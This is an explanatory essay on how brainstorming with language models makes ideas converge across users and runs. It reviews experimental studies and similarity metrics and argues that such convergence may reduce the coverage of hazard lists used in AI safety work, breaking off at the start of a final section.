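# Convergence of ideas in language-model brainstorming and its effect on the coverage of hazard lists

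## What it means for ideas to converge, and why a hazard list needs breadth

Many people now brainstorm with large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text. They use them to name products, plan campaigns or list what could go wrong with a new system. The individual suggestions are often good, but a large share of those collected from different users or repeated runs repeat the same ideas in different words.

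An idea pool is all the ideas collected for one task, whether from many people, many runs or many models. Collective diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another. Homogenization is a fall in collective diversity caused by using language models. It is more serious when the task is to list dangers than when it is to write a slogan, because people plan their precautions from the list.

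### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A fixed prompt with fixed settings therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and the first answer in each new conversation that opens with that prompt is one draw from it.

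Suppose a town library asks a model for a way to attract teenagers. Half of the probability falls on a video-game night, a fifth on a homework club and a tenth on a film workshop, while 200 other ideas share the remaining fifth equally. If the library asks a hundred times in fresh conversations, it should expect about fifty game nights, and some 180 of the 200 rarer ideas will not come up at all. Asking again does nothing to the distribution. (Asking for more ideas within one conversation is a little different, since the earlier ideas become part of the prompt and shift the probabilities for the next one.)

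Lennart Meincke, who led a study of brainstorming with ChatGPT at the Wharton business school, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that repeated sessions yield few distinct ideas because "they all come from the same underlying distribution". He also described the model as averaging the likeliest completions, but that is a looser description. The model draws one completion at a time, so an unlikely idea can appear on any draw, though it seldom does. People repeat each other too, but they have different jobs and memories to draw on, while every run of one model on the same question uses the same set of probabilities.

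### Good ideas and varied ideas

Suppose the library collects ten of the model's answers and has its staff score each one out of ten. Every answer gets an 8. Six are game nights with different names and themes, three are homework clubs and one is a film workshop. Ten staff members then write down one idea each. Their ideas are all different, but they average 6 and two are hopeless. Anyone who compares the ideas one at a time will prefer the model's. But the model has produced only three distinct ideas, while the staff have produced eight, not counting the hopeless ones.

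A single idea can be good or original, but only a pool of ideas can be diverse, so a person who sees only their own session cannot judge collective diversity. A themed game night may seem fresh to a librarian, and may be new to that library, while the model proposes it to every other library that asks. Collective diversity can also fall while individual ideas improve. In the experiments that Knowledge at Wharton reports, ChatGPT had both effects, and several participants, working separately, gave an invented toy the same name.

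### Hazards and coverage

A hazard is a way a system or its use could lead to harm, by accident or by intent. For example, an assistant that drafts discharge letters for a hospital might copy a wrong dose into a letter, or staff might stop checking its drafts. A misuse route is a hazard in which someone deliberately uses the system to do harm, such as committing fraud or stealing patient records. Security analysts use the term "threat elicitation" for the step in which they list possible threats to a system.

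The meaning of "hazard" varies between fields. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for the source of a path to harm, such as a dangerous model capability, and calls the whole path a risk scenario. The broader sense, which covers both sources and paths, suits a discussion of lists because people brainstorming about danger write down both without sorting them.

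Coverage is the share of the relevant hazards that appear at least once in a list:

coverage = (relevant hazards listed at least once) ÷ (all relevant hazards)

If the hospital assistant has 20 relevant hazards, a list of 30 entries, many of which repeat the hazard of wrong facts in the letter, might include only 8 of them, for a coverage of 40%, because duplicates don't increase coverage. A list of 12 entries, each about a different relevant hazard, has a coverage of 60%.

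A list can also include a hazard but describe it in too little detail to be useful. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of how well language models carry out hazard analysis for cars, reports that the models often named the main malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a curve or a slippery surface. Somebody has to judge whether "brakes respond late" covers "brakes respond late on a wet bend" before counting anything.

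The denominator is even harder to determine and is usually unknown, because anyone who had the full list of relevant hazards would not need to brainstorm. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI, observes that many of the risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts". Past incidents are of limited help with a new technology, and Murray and colleagues note that little data exists on harms directly linked to AI systems.

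The total number of hazards also depends on how finely a team divides them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, sort attacks by actor, target and method. Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets make twenty pairs before counting methods, and each target group combines several industries. A team could defend a count of twenty hazards or of several hundred.

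Researchers who want to quantify coverage anyway have to compare a hazard list against a reference, such as a list that experts drew up. The score then measures coverage of the experts' list, so a hazard list can score perfectly and still miss hazards that the experts missed.

### One good idea, or all the hazards

A company that brainstorms a new product will build only one or a few of the ideas. If q₁, q₂, …, qₙ are the qualities of the ideas, theıvalue of the session to the company is roughly the quality of the best one, max(q₁, …, qₙ). The session therefore succeeds if it produces one excellent idea, even if the other ideas are dull or are copies of it.

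A hazard list should be judged by what it omits. Let p be the probability that a hazard leads to harm if nobody prepares for it, and s the severity of that harm. The expected harm from an incomplete list is roughly the sum of p × s over the hazards it omits. Describing one hazard brilliantly doesn't reduce the harm from omitted hazards, and listing fifty versions of it only adds reading time. A single omitted hazard with a large p × s can outweigh everything the list got right.

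The difference between product design and hazard listing is one of degree. Product designers also want variety, because a wider search is more likely to turn up an excellent idea. Christian Terwiesch, a co-author of the Wharton study, warned in Knowledge at Wharton that people who consult only ChatGPT will "soon run out of ideas". Safety teams don't need every conceivable hazard, and in practice they cut their lists heavily. Anthropic states in its February 2026 Risk Report that it concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In their cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues removed near-duplicates and chose nine scenarios based on realism, how common such attacks have been, and how much they expected AI to help the attacker.

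Critics can dispute this kind of pruning, though, because they can read the reasons for dropping a scenario and argue that it should have stayed, whereas no one is in a position to object to the absence of a hazard that nobody thought of. The criteria can also make a narrow first list narrower, because a preference for attacks with a long record works against unfamiliar entries, which the brainstorm was already least likely to produce.

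Most of the evidence on homogenization comes from creative tasks, such as inventing toys and the like in the Wharton study, so it is unclear how far it applies to hazards. The sampling argument holds for any prompt, so it is reasonable to expect some repetition in hazard lists, though how much is harder to guess. Hazard lists draw partly on documented failures and published classifications, and a model trained on much of this text may produce a wider range of hazards than of toys. Or it may return the well-documented hazards on every run and miss those specific to the system. Some agreement is also correct, as when a hundred runs all mention leaked records for a system that handles medical files.

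### How an omission travels

Other people act on a hazard list after it is written. According to Murray and colleagues, developers of the most capable AI models mostly follow an if-then pattern: if a test shows a certain level of a dangerous capability, the developer applies a certain set of safeguards. Someone first has to decide which capabilities to test for.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety policies that AI companies publish, quotes one company's policy of holding workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios. If the experts find any, the company designs new assessments to test for them. Under such a policy, a danger that no one raises in the workshop is not added to the list, so it gets no test of its own. Without a test, no result can cross a threshold and trigger the safeguards that depend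 on it.

Developers tend to list hazards informally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes that developers borrow a structured method from safety engineering, finds that the companies' descriptions mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but no systematic procedure. The listed hazards are then used in the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Murray and colleagues give an example of a claim that a safety case might need to support, "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". This is a claim about coverage, and anyone making it has to do so without knowing the total number of hazards.

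In car safety, engineers derive requirements from the hazard list almost mechanically. They rate each hazardous event for exposure (how often the situation arises), severity, and controllability (how well the driver could avoid the harm). A fixed rule turns the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the engineering requirements are. *SAFARI* points out that one wrong controllability rating can change the level. A reviewer can find a wrong rating by checking it, but checking the ratings won't reveal an event that is missing from the list.

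A hazard missing from the list may still be prevented or discovered. Some safeguards, such as limits on who may use a system, work against dangers their designers never considered, and incidents or open-ended testing can expose what a list left out. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes two Anthropic tools. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly and may find something unexpected. Bloom generates scenarios around a behaviour that a researcher has already named and measures how often it occurs, so it does not test for behaviours that no one has named. Bloom's tests can also outnumber the ideas behind them. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each.

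### Language models as drafters of risks

Some teams already have models write the entries. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) presents a tool inside the online whiteboard Miro that suggests risks of a given use of AI. To generate a new risk, the tool prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as an expert participant in a brainstorming exercise and give one risk in under ten words, labeled with one of six categories such as "Malicious Uses" or "Misinformation Harms". The instructions focus on the quality of that one risk, which should be concrete about how the harm happens. Misclassifying the résumés of people with non-English names counts as a good answer, and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one. The category labels may make the answers somewhat more varied, but a team that sends this prompt twenty times for the same use of AI is still making twenty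 draws, as the library was.

A larger case comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) wanted to produce realistic scenarios for testing AI in financial services, mainly through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). First, experts from the sector filled in a worksheet about their uses for AI, including the negative impacts they expected. This yielded six uses, including cyber defence, filing suspicious-activity reports and internal call-centre support.

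A language model then expanded the six uses into 107 detailed scenarios in three stages. It first drafted titles and descriptions, then core elements such as users, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally a full narrative with an evaluation objective for each scenario. People reviewed the output at every stage to keep the scenarios close to real operations.

Review of this kind can readily catch an unrealistic risk, because the risk is on the page. It is less likely to catch a missing one, because the reviewer has to think of it unaided while looking at a page of plausible entries. The total of 107 scenarios does not show how many different risks the set covers either. There are about eighteen scenarios for each use, and eighteen sound scenarios could contain eighteen different risks or only five. Choong and colleagues describe the six uses as illustrative and by no means exhaustive for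 the sector, so a risk that arises only in another use would be missing from the set, however well the model and the reviewers did their work.

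## Experiments in which people brainstorm with a language model

People who brainstorm with a language model may produce different ideas from one another even if the model repeats itself, because they can reject, rework or build on its suggestions. Researchers test whether users' ideas converge by giving a model to only some participants and comparing the groups' ideas.

### Stories that improve and converge

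Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly divided the writers into three groups. One group wrote alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Of the writers who could use GPT-4, 88.4% did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4.

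Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Access to a single idea raised the scores by less, 5.4% and 3.7%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on a short creativity test beforehand, in which they had to name ten words as unlike each other as possible. High scorers wrote equally well with or without the model.

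To compare the stories with each other, Doshi and Hauser used embedding similarity, a number for how close two texts are in meaning. A model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

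Doshi and Hauser multiplied this by 100 and compared each story with the average vector of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Short stories for the same audience already have a lot in common, and the scores of the human-only stories spanned only 8.10 points on a scale that runs to 100. The increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These percentages are rough because the two most extreme stories determine the range, but the direction of the effect is clear.

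The writers seem to have stayed close to the model's ideas. Their stories were about 5% more similar to the AI idea they had received than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The writers' ratings of their own work did not differ between the groups. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by asking the model, but the stories as a group become less varied.

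The experiment collected only one story per writer, so it could not show whether the model narrows each person's thinking or gives different people the same ideas. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, separated the two by collecting many ideas from each person. They recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 33, each of whom used ChatGPT 3.5 for two tasks and the Oblique Strategies for two others. The Oblique Strategies are a deck of cards for artists who are stuck, with instructions such as "Turn it upside down". Participants suggested improvements to a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle in two of the tasks, and in the other two they suggested what would happen if fog hid everything but people's feet or if gravity became very weak. They had eight minutes per task and produced 1,271 ideas in total.

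The ideas within one person's list were about equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also listed more ideas, in more categories and in more detail, so each list looked richer on its own. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the model gives similar ideas to different users but doesn't limit individual users to one line of thought.

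The sample of 33 is small, but comparing against the cards is a better test than comparing against no tool, because the cards also give people something to react to. If the same pattern held for hazards, an analyst using a model would get a longer list covering more categories, but would have no reason to suspect that an analyst at another company had much the same list.

### Five experiments and one toy castle

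The best-known figures on convergence come from experiments that Lee and Chung ran to test a different question, whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas more creative. In ThePrint, they describe five experiments in which participants used ChatGPT, used Google search or worked unaided. The tasks included suggesting gifts, designing toys from everyday objects and finding a new use for an old tennis racket and a garden hose. Each participant submitted one idea, and outside judges rated it without knowing how the participant had worked. ChatGPT users had the most creative ideas on average.

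In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Wharton researchers Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the same ideas as pools. They accept that ChatGPT improved the average idea but found the pools produced with ChatGPT less varied.

The most extreme result came from a task in which participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from Wharton's Mack Institute, where Meincke and Terwiesch work, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Nine of these participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today describes the other 6% as unique, compared with 100% of the ideas in the human-only group.

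These percentages depend on what counts as the same concept. Axios' *Study* (2025) defines a "unique concept" in the reanalysis as a group of one or more ideas that did not overlap with any others in the set. A person or program has to decide whether a castle with a breeze and a windmill in a castle are the same concept, and a broader concept such as "castle toy" would produce more overlap. Nine identical names are harder to attribute to how a concept is defined.

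The 94% overlap rate also doesn't determine how many distinct concepts the pool contained. Suppose 94 of 100 ideas overlap with at least one other. If the 94 fall into pairs, the pool has 47 shared concepts and 6 unique ones, or 53 in all. If the 94 are all versions of one castle, the pool has only 7 concepts. The overlap rate is the same in both cases, but the first pool is far more useful.

The 94% also comes from a single task, the toy task, so it should not be taken as typical. Across all five experiments, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found a significant drop in diversity in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons, which is strong evidence that ChatGPT users converged on other tasks too.

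Axios reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts of any group, so outside help doesn't in itself make people's ideas converge. One plausible reason is that people who search type different queries, open different pages and still have to turn what they read into an idea, whereas ChatGPT supplies a finished toy idea, sometimes with a name. Participants in the ChatGPT condition used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, but its ideas were still much less varied than people's.

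### A person or a model as partner

Most of these experiments compare working with a model to working alone, but people in offices can often ask a colleague instead. Clin Lai, Simone Luchini, Nina Lauharatanahirun and Roger Beaty tested this option in *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a study with preregistered hypotheses and methods. They randomly assigned 208 people to work with either another person (68 pairs) or GPT-4o (72 people). The partners took turns listing unusual uses for everyday objects and writing short stories.

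In *Q&A*, an interview published by Penn State University, Beaty told McAuliffe (2026) that two people working together listed about 10 uses for each object, while a person and the model together listed about 12. The model used about 13 words to describe an idea, while people used 3. Once the researchers accounted for length, the model's advantage in originality disappeared. When they pooled everyone's ideas, those from people working with the model were more alike than those from human pairs. Ideas became more varied over a session in both kinds of pair, but the increase was larger in human pairs.

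Some of this gap comes from the study's design. The human-human pool drew on 136 people, while the human-AI pool drew on 72 people and one model that took part in every session, so the human-AI pool would probably have been narrower even if the model had influenced no one. The more telling result is that, even with their partners' ideas removed, people produced more varied ideas when working with another person than with GPT-4o. Lai's interpretation is that they may have been less engaged when working with the model.

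PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a similar comparison between human pairs, people using Google and people using ChatGPT. The human pairs were again the best at producing divergent ideas.

The Penn State study had no group of people working alone, so it cannot show whether a model is better than no partner. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) made that comparison with 75 participants, some of whom could request ideas from a model inside a brainstorming app. When the model's ideas were counted along with the person's, the assisted sessions produced more ideas in more categories than the solitary ones, and scored higher on novelty and value. The assisted participants' own ideas were no better than those of people working alone, and may have been fewer. But the number of categories in each session is weak evidence of how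 many the sessions covered together. As in the experiment with the cards, every session could cover more categories while all the sessions covered the same ones.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes the broadest check so far, a preprint by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer. They combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that, overall, people using generative AI produced work that was significantly more alike than that of people working alone. The effect was strongest for defined problems, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker for writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, with no clear difference among those three. Studies of real essays and artworks from before and after the spread of AI tools showed a small but significant drop in diversity.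 A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike on new tasks after they stop using the model, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

The result for defined problems is probably the most relevant to safety work, because a question like "What could go wrong with this hospital assistant?" is closer to the transport question than to the paperclip task. It suggests that making a task more specific will not prevent convergence by itself, although the result is not about hazard lists.

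### When AI ideas made the pool more varied

A large experiment found the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers in 48 countries. Participants suggested creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of pants. Before writing each idea, they ranked a set of examples by creativity. In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, they also included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT-3.5, with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated. Each new idea became an example for later participants, and a new chain of ideas began after every 20 responses.

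Ashkinaze and colleagues measured collective diversity as the median distance in meaning between pairs of submitted ideas. Diversity was higher with many AI examples than in the control condition. The effect size, measured by Cliff's delta (which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference), was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. A delta of 0.31 means that a randomly drawn diversity value from the AI condition would exceed one from the control condition about 65% of the time. With only a few AI examples, the effect was small (0.11) when the ideas were unlabeled, and diversity did not increase significantly when they were labeled. The AI examples did not make individual ideas more or less creative.

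The way diversity changed along the chains suggests why. In the control condition, ideas grew more alike as people read and imitated their predecessors. Diversity fell by about 0.39 points per response on a distance scale multiplied by 100. Showing people many AI examples raised that slope by 0.53 points without labels and by 0.57 with them, leaving it nearly flat at between +0.14 and +0.18. The AI ideas therefore seem to have mostly prevented the decline seen in the human-only chains. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly suggest that outside ideas partly reset the group's convergence.

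Two features of the design help to reconcile this finding with the toy-castle result. The first is how people encountered the model's ideas. Lee and Chung's participants could ask ChatGPT for an answer and submit it. Participants in the chain experiment saw some AI ideas among human ones, ranked them and then had to write their own, without a chat window where they could ask for a finished idea. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure and suggest that it may increase diversity, whereas active use reduces it.

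The studies also used different comparison groups, which may matter just as much. Lee and Chung compared ChatGPT users with people who had not seen each other's ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw only the latest few ideas from their own group, where ideas were already converging. A model can add variety to a group that keeps recycling its own ideas and still reduce variety among people who would otherwise think independently. But the Penn State pairs' ideas became more varied over time, so human contact doesn't always cause convergence. Those pairs had to keep adding to a list of uses, which discourages repetition, whereas each person in the chains added one idea after reading six others.

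Many hazard lists begin in a workshop, where participants hear each other's suggestions, so the chain experiment's control group is closer to common practice than a set of isolated individuals would be. It is reasonable to expect a few AI-generated entries to help a workshop that has started to focus on one topic, although the experiment collected ideas about shoes and tires, not hazards. It also did not test what happens when a workshop has a model do the whole exercise.

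### Thinking first and asking afterwards

If seeing a model's ideas too early is part of the problem, people could write down their own ideas first. *Timing Matters* (2025) recommends this to designers of writing tools, who could delay access to the model until users have drafted some ideas. The argument relies on a distinction between divergent thinking, in which people generate many possibilities, and convergent thinking, in which they organize them and settle on one. A model's orderly suggestions may fix the direction of people's thinking if they arrive during the divergent stage. People who have already written down scattered ideas have more starting points and are less likely to lose them.

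Doshi and Hauser's experiment also fits this explanation. The writers could get an AI idea before they began, and their stories stayed close to it. Meincke suggests in Penn Today that company teams begin with the customer needs they find in human ideas and bring in AI afterwards.

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* reviews older research in which people brainstorming alone tended to follow a single train of thought and produce many ideas in one category. A prompt from outside can break that habit, which is a reason not to put off using a language model indefinitely.

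There is also little direct evidence on whether the person or the AI should go first. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* describes a randomized trial in which 112 students wrote stories with the AI going first, the AI going second, both working in parallel, or no AI. As the title indicates, taking turns with the AI impaired creativity, so having people go first may not be enough. The trial measured the creativity of the stories, which can change without affecting collective diversity.

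Independently of these results, a team has a reason to write its own hazard list before reading a model's. As long as nobody deletes good entries, the final list then contains every relevant hazard the team found alone, plus any it adds after consulting the model, so its coverage can't be lower than that of the team's own list. If the team reads the model's list first, it ends up with hazards from that list and any others it can still think of. Those others might include hazards that the model's list brought to mind, but they might also lack some that the team would have found alone, and nobody would know which ones. A team that writes first can still use the model's list later to look for further hazards, so it keeps most of the benefit of being prompted.

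People who expect a model to fill the gaps may put less work into H. A team could reduce this risk by having members submit their lists separately before anyone uses the model, which would also prevent them from imitating each other.

### From forks and toys to hazards

The tasks in these experiments were mostly short and needed no special knowledge. The volunteers in the chain experiment spent less than two and a half minutes on each response. Listing the hazards of a medical system can take a team weeks, with access to design documents, incident records and people who know how the hospital works in practice. The extra time and information could make analysts' ideas differ from one another in ways that an eight-minute task involving a stuffed toy could not.

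The models are also old. The experiments with known versions used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer publications don't always involve newer models. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), participants had four-minute chats with GPT-4, and the human-AI collaboration data in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) also came from people working with GPT-4. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the toy experiments shows that the size of the effect can change between models, so no percentage from these studies is a safe estimate for a current model.

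A more basic difficulty is that creative tasks have no complete set of right answers. Nobody can say which brick-and-fan toys a pool ought to contain, so these experiments can measure variety but not omissions. Lower variety can accompany either better or worse coverage. Suppose the hospital assistant has 20 relevant hazards. Five unaided analysts list 25 different concerns, of which 10 are relevant and the rest are fanciful or trivial. Five analysts using a model list 15 different concerns, of which 12 are relevant. The second pool is less diverse but covers 60% of the relevant hazards, compared with 50% for the first. If the model instead led all five analysts to the same 6 hazards, coverage would be at most 30%.

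Some evidence suggests that results differ for tasks with a definite target. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups tried to guess a hidden word, and mixed groups of people and AI performed best while keeping their guesses diverse. Hazard analysts also have targets to find, but unlike the players, they get no signal that they are close to a danger they haven't named.

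It is also unclear how expertise would change the results. An engineer who knows a system well might reject generic suggestions that a student would accept, but might rely on the model more for unfamiliar parts of the system. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a hint of this. When participants knew which ideas came from AI, they borrowed more from them on the harder objects. The researchers call this finding speculative because they tested only five objects. If it held for safety analysts, they would rely on the model most for the hazards they understand least, where they are also least able to notice its omissions.

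## How far models repeat themselves and each other, and how this is measured

Researchers can measure how much of this sameness comes from the model itself by running tests without human participants. They send one prompt to a model many times and compare the answers, or send it to dozens of models and check whether those from different companies give the same ideas. The amount of repetition they find depends on how they judge whether two answers are alike, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how to do that.

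### Ways to measure variety

Most studies start with embedding similarity, the cosine score that Doshi and Hauser applied to stories. A pool of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 answers make 1,225. Researchers report the average similarity over all pairs, or the share of pairs above a threshold such as 0.8. A program can calculate this for millions of answers, but the score reflects topic, wording, length and tone as well as the idea. "The assistant copies a wrong dose into the letter" and "The assistant sends the letter to the wrong patient" may get a high score because they share a setting and several words, even though the hospital needs different precautions against each.

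Two other measures use the same vectors. Rao's quadratic entropy is one minus the average similarity across all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, and it is zero when every answer has the same vector. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the vectors spread in. The vectors in a pool can be very similar and still vary slightly in many directions, so these two measures sometimes rank the same pools in opposite orders.

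A clustering program sorts the vectors into groups of close neighbours, and researchers can treat each group as one idea. The number of groups depends on the program and its settings. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran three standard methods on the same 2,150 metaphors about time and got 42, 5 and 4 groups.

Someone can instead read each answer and label its core idea. The labels leave out tone and length, and a second reader can check them against the text. As with the toy concepts, the result still depends on how finely the reader divides ideas. Short answers such as "oak" can be matched exactly, which avoids most of this judgment.

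Once every answer has a label, the effective number of ideas summarises how evenly the answers spread over the labels. If p₁, p₂, …, pₖ are the shares of the k ideas in the pool, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Suppose 80% of the answers about the hospital assistant concern wrong facts in the letter, 10% leaked records, 5% staff who stop checking, and 5% letters sent to the wrong patient. The four terms are 0.179, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to about 0.708, so the effective number of hazards is exp(0.708), or about 2.03. The pool contains four hazards but is only about as diverse as a pool of two equally common ones. If each of the four had a share of 25%, the effective number would be 4.

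### Seventy models, a hundred questions

Researchers often test variety with small artificial tasks, such as asking a model for random numbers or names. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real users' questions. It takes 26,070 English-language queries from logs of conversations with GPT-4 models. Each query has many acceptable answers. Examples include a request for a joke about electric vehicles and one for a smartwatch feature that would suit older people. About 15% of the queries ask for brainstorming or ideas.

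To check that the questions were open-ended, the researchers showed 100 of them to human raters, with three raters per question. In 81% of the ratings, the rater thought the question had at least three reasonable answers, and in 35%, more than twenty.

The main test used 100 queries and more than 70 models, with detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each query 50 times, at settings that allow random variation. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When two different models answered the same query, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models.

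Two smaller checks suggest that the repetition did not depend much on how many answers a question allowed or how it was worded. When at least one rater thought a question allowed more than twenty answers, the models' answers were only slightly more varied, with an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the other questions. The researchers also paraphrased each of 30 queries four times. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to different wordings of the same question.

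To measure overlap between models, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a query and selected the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one if every model's answers were distinctive. In the best-known example, the prompt was "Write a metaphor involving time". According to the 2025 paper, the 1,250 responses formed "just two primary clusters", one around time as a river and one around time as a weaver.

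None of this work tested hazard lists, and the choice of queries makes the results even harder to extend to misuse routes. Jiang and colleagues kept only queries that the source data labels as non-toxic and non-harmful, which would tend to exclude questions about how someone might abuse a system.

### What two different ideas score

When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the comparison between answers to unrelated prompts, they found a median similarity of 0.11. That baseline is low because such answers, for example one about a new religion and one about extra oxygen in the air, have no topic, vocabulary or format in common. Any writer who stays on the subject, human or machine, would score above it. It is more useful to compare a similarity of 0.8 with the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

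Schaeffer and colleagues calculated this baseline from responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared, covering 43 of the original models. For 50 prompts, they used a clustering program to group the answers, and the median similarity between answers in different clusters was 0.72. For 15 of those prompts, they used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to assign each of 100 answers per prompt to one core idea, and the median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70. The second result is more convincing because the labels came from the text alone, whereas the clusters came from the same vectors as the similarity scores.

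Answering the same prompt in a similar style is therefore enough to give two answers a similarity of about 0.7. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold at a sampling setting meant to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% exceeded it when the labels were used to tell ideas apart, and 32% when clustering was used. The overall rate is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so the excess is real, but it is much smaller than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

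The baseline also varies widely between prompts. The typical similarity of two ideas labeled as different ranged from 0.33 on one prompt to 0.81 on another, so a score of 0.75 could indicate near-copies on one prompt and unrelated ideas on another. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked how well similarity identifies repeated ideas. A randomly drawn pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too unreliable for removing duplicates from a hazard list by similarity score alone, because some of the deleted entries would be separate hazards.

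Schaeffer and colleagues built this baseline from model answers, which they acknowledge is a weakness. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, the baseline is too high and hides some of the homogenization. Labels that divide ideas too finely would also raise the baseline, because some pairs labeled "different" would really be the same idea. Measuring these errors would require answers from people.

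*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about relying on a single score. It applies 25 measures to models' answers and compares them with people's judgments of similarity. Those judgments reflect both content and form, but embeddings of whole answers capture content only partly and form hardly at all. By these measures, current models' answers are similar in content but differ in vocabulary and organisation.

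### One river and many small streams

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers to the time prompt, with "involving" changed to "about". They sampled 15 models 50 times each. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and most were newer than the original ones. Claude Fable 5 then recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. There were 37 images in all, including rarer ones such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The original responses have a similar distribution, but weaving, supposedly the second cluster, is even rarer there, appearing in 3.3% of answers.

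The effective number of images changes a lot with the treatment of those menus:

| Pool of time metaphors | Share of answers with a river | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mostly newer models, all 750 answers | 80.5% | 6.2 |
| The same models, only the 617 answers with a single metaphor | 85.1% | 1.9 |
| 43 of the original models, all 2,150 answers | 90.2% | 7.1 |

Five of the 15 newer models produced all the menus, and 26 of the 37 images occurred nowhere else. In the original pool, one model answered with brainstorming lists and accounts for much of the tail. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.1 to about 2.

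People looking for hazards normally ask for a list, and a model that has to name ten hazards can't stop after the most obvious one. Results from prompts that ask for a single idea could therefore understate the range of hazards a team would get, although none of these studies tested this with hazards.

The time prompt is also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues chose eleven other topics before collecting any data, and had the model label 100 answers on each. Metaphors about change were the least varied, with an effective number of 1.6 ideas, and time came next. Ambition and silence had almost 4, and nature had 4.9, which is three times the figure for time but still small for fifteen models that could choose any image.

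### What is left of the hivemind

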